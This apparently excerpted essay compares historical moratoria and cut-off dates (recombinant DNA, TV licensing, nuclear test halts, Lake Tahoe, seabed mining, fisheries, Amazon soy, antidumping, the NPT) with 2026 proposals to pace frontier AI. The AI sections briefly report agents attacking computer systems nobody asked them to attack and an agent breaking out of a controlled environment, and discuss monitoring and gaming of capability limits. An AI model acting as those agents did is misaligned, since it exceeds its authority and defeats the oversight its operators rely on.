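Most of the cities and counties that froze data-center permits are still writing the rules meant to follow the freeze. Older halts in genetics, broadcasting, weapons testing and land use have ended, so we can see who obeyed them and whether they prevented a rush. A fifth case, deep-seabed mining, shows what can happen when many countries want a halt but can't agree on one.

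### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors. This worried colleagues because *E. coli*, the bacterium used to copy such DNA, also lives in the human gut. After Berg lectured on the work in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

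In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique, so the people best able to break the halt were among those asking for it.

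The halt began when the letter was published. Biologists had discussed the danger openly since the summer of 1973, so a laboratory could have rushed to do an experiment before the halt. That might have produced a paper, but it would not have given the laboratory a right to continue the work. Other experiments continued, though the letter advised caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids.

Seven months later about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and replaced the halt with graded precautions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles behind them: scientists should plan containment as part of an experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk. Most work resumed, but the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research,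 issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Few laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A biologist who ignored the halt would have risked their reputation and their next NIH grant. The guidelines made the threat to funding explicit. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco destroyed their clones of a rat insulin gene because they had made them in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They started again with an approved plasmid.

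The halt did not slow the competition to own the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. Biologists were also lucky with their timing, because Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, did not start until April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private firms, and if Berg's group had written its letter three years later, it would have had to persuade investors too.

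### Television licenses, 1948 to 1952

Early American television stations interfered with each other because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had placed them too close together. On September 30, 1948, the FCC stopped granting new station permits while it revised its channel assignments. It had held hearings that summer but had not announced a cutoff date that applicants could rush to meet. The FCC also set aside about 300 pending applications, so filing a new one no longer helped anyone get a channel.

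Companies that already held a construction permit could finish building, so the number of stations on the air rose from fewer than 40 to 108 during the freeze. The FCC expected the freeze to last six months, but disputes over color television and educational channels helped stretch it to three and a half years. In that time the number of American homes with a television rose from under a million to about 15 million.

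The owners of those 108 stations had the new audience to themselves. Many cities had only one station, and some, including Denver, had none. In Pittsburgh, DuMont opened a station in January 1949 under a permit it held before the freeze, and had no local competitor until 1953. It sold the station in 1954 for nearly $10 million. The freeze made existing permits worth more than they would have been under the old rules, just as a ban on new manufacturers can enrich the existing ones.

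The new plan, published in April 1952, made room for about 2,000 stations. Many had to use ultra-high frequencies (UHF), which most existing sets could not receive without a converter, while the older stations kept the better frequencies. In Providence, Rhode Island, a UHF station opened in April 1954 and closed fifteen months later, after losing an average of $11,000 a month. Congress did not require new television sets to receive UHF until the 1960s. The FCC used the freeze to produce a workable engineering plan, but because it left the early stations where they were, the advantage they gained from the freeze lasted at least another decade.

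### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The suspension would begin on October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to start, so American weapons laboratories had ten weeks' warning.

The United States hurried to test, setting off eight nuclear devices in Nevada between September 12 and September 30, then 29 in October, four of them on the last day. Officials canceled one more because bad weather had pushed it past midnight. From 1945 to 1992, the country averaged fewer than two tests a month. At September's pace, October would have had about 13, which suggests that the deadline added around 16. The true number may be higher, since the laboratories already knew about the deadline in September.

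The Soviet Union tested on November 1 and 3, then stopped as well. For almost three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union conducted no tests. No treaty required this, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, and conducted 45 tests in two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started preparing while the halt was still in force. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

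During the halt, negotiators failed to agree on a permanent ban, largely because they disagreed over how to detect underground explosions. The 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones. The halt probably delayed tests more than it prevented them. The October rush brought some forward, and the 1961 series made up for others.

### Lake Tahoe, 1981 to 1984

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, is famous for its clear water. Soil that washes off building sites clouds the water by feeding algae. In 1980 the two states ordered their joint planning agency to write a stricter plan. Until the plan was ready, each city and county could issue no more building permits than it had in 1978. For 32 months from August 1981, the agency also halted nearly all building on the most sensitive land, such as steep slopes and stream banks. People who had bought a lot there but not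 yet built on it had to wait.

Several hundred owners sued, arguing that even a short ban on all building takes their property for a time, so the Constitution requires the government to pay for it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that paying for every delay would make ordinary government too expensive or "encourage hasty decision-making," as quoted in the planning newsletter CP&DR.

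Stevens also wrote that if governments could not afford moratoria, owners would have a reason to build quickly, before a plan could take effect, and the result would be "inefficient and ill-conceived growth." A halt that covers everyone also treats neighbors alike, so nobody loses out by waiting. The Court still left owners free to argue that a particular delay had gone too far, and suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoria longer than a year.

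The agency finished its plan in April 1984, but California sued at once, and a court blocked the plan until 1987 because it allowed too much building. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, included those years in the length of the halt, for a total of almost six. The owners had a reasonable complaint, since it made no difference to someone who had saved up to build a house whether the agency or a judge caused the delay. Still, the halt worked as Stevens thought a halt should, because nobody could use those years to build on the most fragile slopes.

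### Mining the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific. The International Seabed Authority, created under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, decides who may mine them in international waters. It has issued exploration contracts but has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

Under a 1994 agreement, if a company intends to apply to mine, its member state can demand that the Authority finish the rules within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and can approve it provisionally. Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked this "two-year rule" in June 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian business. The Authority had not finished the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023.

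The rule works in the opposite way to a moratorium, because it puts officials under time pressure and may let the applicant proceed if they miss the deadline. More than 30 countries have called for a moratorium or a pause, but others object, so the Authority has adopted neither. No mining contracts have been approved, however, which has had much the same effect as a moratorium.

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied within days. The regulator has since certified the company's exploration application, the first certification since Trump took office. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the regulator withheld the documents the public needed to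 comment. The company expects a decision on its license and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A second company, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an earlier stage of the same process in June, as Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.

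James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, sees the American route as a way around UN protections. Still, a company that has paid for years of exploration can fairly object when an international body never finishes its rules, since an endless delay amounts to a ban that nobody voted for. But the two-year rule was meant to solve that problem, and a company that can apply to a different government has less reason to wait for any international rule.

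The United States is also opening its own waters. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. At that price a company can afford to claim far more seabed than it will mine, just as Texas developers claim far more electricity than they will use.

### Why some halts held

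| Halt | Warning before it began | How long it lasted | Who could stop a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | A year of open discussion, no date | 7 months | NIH, journals and colleagues |
| Television licenses | Summer hearings, no date | 42 months | The FCC |
| Nuclear tests | 10 weeks, with a date | 34 months | Nobody |
| Building at Lake Tahoe | A year of planning under a cap on permits | 32 months | The planning agency |
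| Seabed mining | Years of calls for a halt | Not adopted | The Authority, for members only |

The halts that held longest against people who wanted to break them had a gatekeeper who controlled a step nobody could skip. A broadcaster needed an FCC license, and a builder at Lake Tahoe needed the agency's permission. The length of a halt mattered less, since the television freeze held to the end even though it lasted eight months longer than the nuclear one.

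A halt can also work without a small, friendly field. The FCC stopped about 300 competing applicants, and the Tahoe agency stopped hundreds of owners. A small field helped the biologists because their halt began as a request, before NIH had any guidelines to enforce.

Nuclear testing is hard to fit to this explanation, because the halt lasted almost three years without a gatekeeper. Each government could detect large explosions in the air, and each expected the other to respond to a test by testing too. Like Fenwick and Oakes with a partial exemption, each did best by doing what its rival did. Such a halt can last a long time, but it can also end suddenly, and whoever has prepared in secret then gains the most.

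Detection matters even more when violations are hard to see. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month after the meeting. The convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a vast germ weapons program. The biologists' agreement had no inspectors either, but a biologist who broke it would have had to publish the experiment to benefit, and so reveal the violation.

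Announcing a halt weeks before a definite start date invites a rush, at least when the people it will bind can act quickly. The laboratories in Nevada could, because they had devices ready to test. The other halts set no future date to act before. Outsiders matter to a halt when they can take what its members have agreed to leave alone. The French bomb of 1960 did not threaten either superpower's lead, but an American mining permit could cover the same nodules that other countries want to protect.

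A halt can also meet all these conditions and still work badly. The television freeze completely stopped speculative filing, but it enriched the companies that had filed early. These five famous cases are not a representative sample, and other factors contributed to each outcome. Still, they suggest four questions for any proposal to pause AI: who controls a step that developers can't skip, when the halt starts, who it doesn't cover, and what those already ahead get to keep.

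### Six months above GPT-4

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, a week earlier. The pause was to start immediately, include all key actors and be verifiable. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

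No major laboratory announced a pause. The letter sensibly set no future start date that labs could rush to beat, but nobody could enforce it. No agency licensed the training of models, and no funder could cut off the companies as NIH could cut off a biologist. The pause also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest, so competitors could have spent the six months catching up. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. That doesn't prove a motive, but it gave OpenAI's defenders an easy reply.

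*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Berg's group, by contrast, could use its time to ask which experiments were risky and how to contain them. But people could also have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and set up inspections, which didn't require a dangerous model to study.

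### The proposals of 2026

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Since the summer, he writes, AI has been speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. His plan is to start with outside evaluators working inside each company, then get companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

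In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that include a speed limit on using new models to build their successors. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, and adds that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

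Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughably short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI is improving itself, it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Under the proposed legal version, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the low end of what Amodei says he wants. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

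OpenAI proposes capability limits instead of waiting times. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

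Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as OpenAI's models enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the idea a company position. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

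A limit based on perplexity would have an advantage over a cap on computing power, because a cap would miss the gains that laboratories keep getting from the same chips. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But companies can't directly compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two, the second model's average score per token will be half as high, so it will look much more capable. Measuring the score per character of text would fix this particular problem.

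Anthropic's reply raises a harder problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes the company's own scores and offers to work on shared measures. He notes that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. The score does not measure what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and following instructions. He also argues that companies could game the measure, and that limiting it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. Similarly, when the nuclear powers banned tests in the air in 1963, they went on testing underground.

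### Would a future limit reward training now?

A limit that starts on a fixed date and exempts existing models would reward early training, just as the licensing bill rewarded Fenwick's early copying. If the date were June 1, a company could start a four-month training run in January instead of March and finish a month before the deadline. It could then keep a model that its competitors may not match for years, an advantage like DuMont's in Pittsburgh.

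OpenAI's proposal would set the limit as a score, which each company would reach when its models became capable enough. Once every company has committed, rushing toward the limit gains little, because each would still have to stop there. The danger is that before then, a company that expects an agreement has reason to pass the likely limit and then ask for an exemption, since its model could remain the most capable one allowed until someone reaches the safety milestone.

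That period might be too short for the negotiators. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about 0.156 a year since February. At the old pace, a model would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace, it would take about seven weeks, which is less warning than Eisenhower gave.

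Companies could also hurry while obeying the limit. They could collect chips, data and training methods while they wait, as Soviet scientists prepared their tests, and the best-prepared company would be the first to pass the old limit when it moved. Some of that preparation is harmless or even useful, but each new limit could start another race. Negotiators could reduce the reward for training past the limit by restricting how models are used as well as how they are trained. A company that broke the limit would then own an expensive model that it could not run, even for its own research.

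There is no good evidence so far that any company has trained a model early to get ahead of such a limit. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain describe began in February 2026, seven months before Amodei's first essay and nine months before OpenAI's proposal. Since then the companies have announced delays. Anthropic postponed its next training run, and Constantin reports that OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a controlled environment. These are the companies' own accounts, and their training schedules are secret, so an outsider could easily miss a rush. Competition would also make them hurry even if they expected no limit.

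### Inspectors, outsiders and leaders

Evaluators inside the companies could do some of a gatekeeper's work. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic has begun admitting them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

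An early attempt at independent assessment shows how much depends on the company's consent. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Checking a limit might be easier than publishing a full assessment, because an evaluator only has to report which side of the limit a model is on. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator would need a test that the company had not trained its model on. An evaluator who finds a violation also needs someone to report it to, and there is no license to revoke.

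A government could play that role for companies on its own territory. The US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market in a day. It has no such power over a laboratory in China, and one of Amodei's reasons not to stop is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that there are other ways to slow China down, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

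Whether that is true depends on the size of the lead, which the two sides estimate at between a few months and about two years. A one-year slowdown would erase the United States' lead at the low estimate and leave it about a year ahead at the high one. But the low estimate assumes that Chinese developers learn a good deal from the output of American models, and they would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. A slowdown would then reduce the lead by less than simple subtraction suggests.

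The other common objection is that the leaders are writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race driven by commerce is dangerous but points out that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is winning it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The television freeze is a strong precedent for his concern, since the stations already on the air gained the most from it.

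A limit on capability would entrench the leaders less than the FCC's freeze on licenses did, as long as it was set above the best existing model. Companies that are behind could keep improving until they reached the limit, while the leader waited. If negotiators set it below the leader's model and exempted that model, they would repeat the FCC's mistake. The leaders of the gene-splicing field also proposed their own halt, but they asked NIH to take over the rules and stopped doing experiments they were better placed to do than anyone else. Fourteen days is a much smaller sacrifice, and Amodei's case for trusting the leaders would be stronger if Congress rather than the companies chose the number.

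## Cut-off dates and rules that take effect at once

Unlike a moratorium, a cut-off date such as Fenwick's March 3 lets people carry on, but they gain no advantage from what they do after it. A rule that takes effect as soon as officials announce it leaves everyone with what they already have and gives nobody time to get more.

Officials who rely on surprise have to finish their work in secret, and a leak can start the rush. If they set a cut-off date instead, they can debate the rule in public for years, as long as people believe the date will hold. With Fenwick's original numbers, a 40% chance that legislators will later move the date and exempt the copying makes copying now as good as waiting.

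### Control dates in American fisheries

Governments that limit a fishery often divide the future catch according to past catches. A crew that expects this can earn a larger share by fishing harder beforehand, which depletes the stock the limit is supposed to protect. In US federal waters, regional councils design the limits and try to prevent such a race by announcing a *control date*.

On December 11, 2005, the council responsible for Pacific cod off Alaska asked the National Marine Fisheries Service, which issues the councils' rules, to set a control date of that same day. In a notice published two months later, the agency warned that fishing after the control date might not count toward any future limit on entry, so anyone who had joined the fishery in January to get a permit had probably wasted their money. The agency said it wanted to discourage speculative entry.

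The warning does not bind the council. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*, a notice about tuna and other migratory fish, says the council may choose a different date, use none, or take no further action. The notice also does not guarantee a place to anyone who fished before the date.

Councils have used this freedom. For part of the West Coast groundfish fishery, the Pacific Fishery Management Council set a control date of November 5, 1999. It later set a second date, September 13, 2006, for the same fishery, again to discourage new boats. Someone who had ignored the first warning and started fishing in 2001 met the second cut-off. In the Northeast, hagfish got a control date in August 2002. *Control Dates for Northeast Fisheries* (2015), a federal status list, shows that no action was under way more than twelve years later.

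Boats fishing for Pacific whiting used to race each other for a shared catch limit. From January 2011, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) gave each company a fixed share instead. According to Midpage's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Penny Pritzker* (2016), the control date was November 6, 2003, but to set the shares the agency counted boats' catches through 2003 and processors' records through 2004. Two companies that had done much more business in the years just before 2010 challenged those dates.

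According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2013), a federal court found NMFS's choice of dates arbitrary in 2011, partly because the agency had not properly explained why the two groups had different end dates. NMFS kept the dates, and the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016) upheld them as reasonable. Courthouse News reported that the appeals court accepted that the agency did not want to reward companies for fishing more after it announced the control date.

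The companies had a fair complaint, because an old date rewards people for what they used to do. By 2011 the date was seven years old, and they said that 34 permits had gone to businesses that gave up whiting in 2003 and now collected a windfall. But if NMFS had counted catches up to 2010, crews in the next fishery would have learned to respond to a control date by racing to catch more fish.

There is little direct evidence on whether control dates reduce speculative fishing. The two whiting companies expanded despite the warning, but they may not have been speculating, since whiting is worth catching even if the catch doesn't count toward a future share. A better test would compare new entry before and after a control date with entry in similar fisheries that had none. The notices show only that the councils expected speculation, and the second groundfish date suggests that the first did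 not end it.

### Soy from newly cleared land

The companies that buy soy from the Brazilian Amazon set a stricter cut-off date. In May 2006, Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation there. By July, the traders that handled about 90% of the region's soy had agreed not to buy any grown on land cleared after July 24. Rausch (2021) notes in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the cut-off fell on the day of the announcement, so farmers had no time to clear land between the two. They could have taken the Greenpeace campaign as a warning, but they would have had to guess what the buyers would do.

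The agreement, though called a moratorium, removed the main reason to clear land for soy without banning the clearing itself. Each year a group of traders, environmental organizations and officials used satellite images to find soy fields on land cleared after the cut-off date. They listed the farms, and the traders stopped buying from them.

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of new soy area in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1%, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, a neighboring region of savanna and woodland that the moratorium did not cover, 11% to 23% of each year's soy expansion from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

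They also found that at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking it. This suggests that farmers took the moratorium more seriously than the law. But the traders checked only the fields where soy grew, while the law covered the whole farm, so farmers had more ways to break the law.

Brazil was also creating reserves and enforcing its forest laws more strictly at the time, so a before-and-after comparison overstates what the traders achieved. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated the effects. Within the Amazon, annual deforestation after 2006 fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suited to soy than on other land. The same comparison in the Cerrado showed a relative fall of 0.42 points, so some of the improvement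 would have happened anyway. A model combining the comparisons estimated the moratorium's own effect at 0.66 points a year. That is a 35% reduction in deforestation on that land, or 18,000 square kilometers of forest saved in ten years, plus or minus 9,000.

In Mato Grosso, the same researchers found no clear effect where the group did not monitor fields and owners had not entered their land in a public register. Deforestation fell most, by 1.53 points, where the group monitored fields and owners had registered their land. The cut-off date had no force unless buyers knew when a field had been cleared and who owned it.

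A farmer kept out of the Amazon could also plant elsewhere. Moffette and Gibbs found in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* that the moratorium pushed soy into the less regulated region next door, but mainly onto old pasture.

None of these studies separates the effect of the cut-off date from the effects of the rest of the agreement. The date probably mattered most to speculators. A rancher who cleared forest in 2010 could not sell the land to a soy farmer years later at the price of good soy land, because the traders would still refuse soy grown there.

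### Brazil moves the line

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land under native vegetation. Many had cleared more than the 20% this allows. In 2012 Brazil revised the law and forgave much of the illegal clearing done before July 22, 2008, mostly on smaller properties. The area that owners had to restore fell from about 50 million hectares to 21 million.

The revision had its own cut-off date, in 2008, so owners who cleared forest in 2011, while the bill was under debate, could not benefit. But critics warned that officials would struggle to prove when a plot had been cleared, so some owners might clear land quickly and claim they had done it earlier. The bigger concern was that owners would expect another amnesty.

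Sant'Anna and Costa (2021), in *Environmental regulation and bail outs under weak state capacity*, tested this on individual properties. They compared owners who had obeyed the old law with owners who had broken it and so received relief. The revision raised the law-abiding owners' rate of forest loss by 0.457 percentage points. The extra loss came to nearly a million hectares between 2012 and 2017, more than half the area that the soy moratorium saved in its first ten years.

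In *Bailing out environmental liabilities*, an earlier version of the paper, Sant'Anna and Costa call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because they expect someone else to bear the consequences. The estimate has a weak point, because the gap between the two groups could have widened even if the law-abiding owners expected nothing. Owners who had broken the law may have had less forest left to clear, or may have become more careful because officials now had records of their land.

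A politician's words can also make people hope for a future favor. *Land Grabbing and Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Sant'Anna, Bragança and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 200,000 public and private properties before and after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019. The results are consistent with the idea that his encouragement of land grabbing led people to clear public land in the hope of later owning it.

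The soy traders also moved their cut-off date when they renewed the moratorium in November 2014. *Soy Moratorium extended until May 2016* (Branco, 2014) reports that they replaced July 2006 with July 2008 to match the new Forest Code. Farmers who had ignored the agreement for its first two years could now sell their soy. According to Branco, soy planting on forbidden land had already grown by 61% in a single season, though the total area was small. The environment minister blamed the increase on high prices.

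Suppose clearing a forested plot costs 20 and adds 100 to its value if the main buyers will accept the crop, but nothing if they won't. An owner will clear it only if they see more than a 20% chance that the buyers will forgive the clearing. After the amnesty of 2012 and the change of date in 2014, a reasonable owner could well have put the chance above 20%.

There was a case for the amnesty. A government that can't make people replant 50 million hectares may do better to waive part of the requirement and enforce the rest. The 2012 law also required all rural owners to join the public register, which made the traders' monitoring more effective. An amnesty that brings people into a system where officials can watch them may be worthwhile once, but a second one is much harder to defend.

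The moratorium has now collapsed. Mato Grosso and other soy states passed laws denying tax breaks to companies whose environmental standards are stricter than the law requires, and major traders withdrew in January 2026. By July, no company remained on the official list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). On August 12, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the agreement and the state laws were both constitutional. Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) notes that the traders' association now refers to the moratorium in the past tense.

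Soy producers had long objected that they could lose their buyers for clearing land legally. That is unfair to an owner who stayed within the 20% limit, but it affects less land than the dispute suggests. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, estimate that ending the agreement makes only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land eligible, while soy farmers already had 1.7 million eligible hectares on their own farms for expansion. They expect an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of nearly half. The environmental group WWF, which supported the moratorium, funded the research.

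Some people want to revive the moratorium with a cut-off date of 2020, to match a European law on deforestation. Rausch and colleagues oppose this because it could lead people to expect yet another amnesty. Land cleared after the moratorium's cut-off date was supposed to stay ineligible forever, whereas the Forest Code lets owners who clear illegally eventually return to compliance.

### Import duties that reach back

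American manufacturers can ask the government for antidumping duties on foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices. The investigation takes months, so importers have time to stock up before any duties apply. If the government finds "critical circumstances," it can collect the duties on goods that arrived up to 90 days before its preliminary decision.

The Commerce Department must first find "massive imports" over a relatively short period, which its regulations normally define as at least 15% more than in an earlier period of the same length. It must also find that there is a history of injurious dumping, or that importers knew, or should have known, that the goods were dumped and likely to hurt American producers. A separate body, the International Trade Commission, must then find that the surge would seriously undermine the duties. It considers the timing and volume of the imports and whether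 stocks rose quickly.

Commerce normally opens an investigation within 20 days of a petition and makes its preliminary antidumping decision 140 days after that. Duties can reach back only 90 days from that decision, to about day 70, so an importer that lands its goods in the first ten weeks avoids them, however large the surge. If Commerce takes the 50 extra days that the law allows in complicated cases, importers have 120 days to do this.

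The second finding also protects importers. In October 2011, the American arm of SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, asked for duties on Chinese solar cells. Commerce found critical circumstances, but in November 2012 the Commission found that the surge would not seriously undermine the duties. Importers therefore owed none of these duties on the cells they had brought in before the preliminary decisions.

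Even a remote chance of paying retroactive duties may discourage some importers. Staiger and Wolak (1994) found in *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection* that imports usually fell during American investigations that ended in duties, by about half as much as duties would have reduced them. The risk of retroactive duties is only one possible reason, since importers that expect duties soon may also look for other suppliers. Imports of particular products may also have surged even where the average fell.

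Importers behaved differently in early 2025, when President Trump was promising broad new tariffs that would not apply to goods already in the country. American imports reached a record of about $419 billion in March, then fell by 16% in April, when the first of the broad tariffs began. This pattern suggests a rush, and it shows how quickly importers can move when nothing stops them. The contrast with antidumping cases doesn't prove that reach-back works, because these tariffs covered far more goods than an antidumping case does.

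### The five nuclear-weapon states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other country that joined had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

A later date would have given countries close to a bomb a reason to test one while diplomats finished the treaty. Because the date was set eighteen months in the past, a country that tested in 1969 would have been condemned and still not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state. The definition covers any "nuclear explosive device," so a country couldn't qualify by calling its explosion peaceful.

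It is hard to say whether the cut-off date prevented any tests. No new country tested between 1967 and 1974, but few could have, and the date didn't forbid testing by countries that stayed out of the treaty. The date did prevent later arguments about who belonged among the five recognized nuclear powers. South Africa, for example, secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991, since the treaty offered no way to join and keep them.

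India never joined. Its leaders objected that the treaty permanently divided countries by what they had done before a date that suited the existing powers. China had first tested in October 1964, just over two years before the cut-off. India exploded its first device in 1974, calling it peaceful, and tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, published the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

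The objection is strong on grounds of fairness, because the countries with the most power in the negotiations already met the cut-off. But moving the date to admit India would have given every other country reason to think that a successful test might eventually earn it recognition too. In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to a compromise that let India buy reactors and fuel for civilian use without joining the treaty, while the 1967 date stayed in place. Pakistan, which had also tested in 1998, then wanted the same treatment.

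### Rules without warning

American agencies can skip the usual public comment period and the wait of at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect if they have "good cause" to find those steps "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." One accepted reason is that announcing the rule in advance would cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

President Nixon combined surprise with a cut-off date in the past when he froze prices and wages on August 15, 1971. He announced the freeze on a Sunday evening, and it began at once. Companies could charge no more than they had in a substantial share of their sales over the previous 30 days, so raising prices that night would have gained them nothing.

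In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths* (1974), a dispute over the price of Atlanta Falcons football tickets, an appeals court accepted the government's reason for giving no notice. The court thought advance warning would have caused "a massive rush to raise prices" before the deadline. The government did not have to wait for the rush, because the incentive was obvious and any shop could change its prices overnight.

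A year before the freeze, Congress had given the president the power to impose one, so a cautious company could have raised its prices in advance, much as Chinese companies later stockpiled H20 chips. A rule that takes effect at once prevents only the last and busiest part of a rush.

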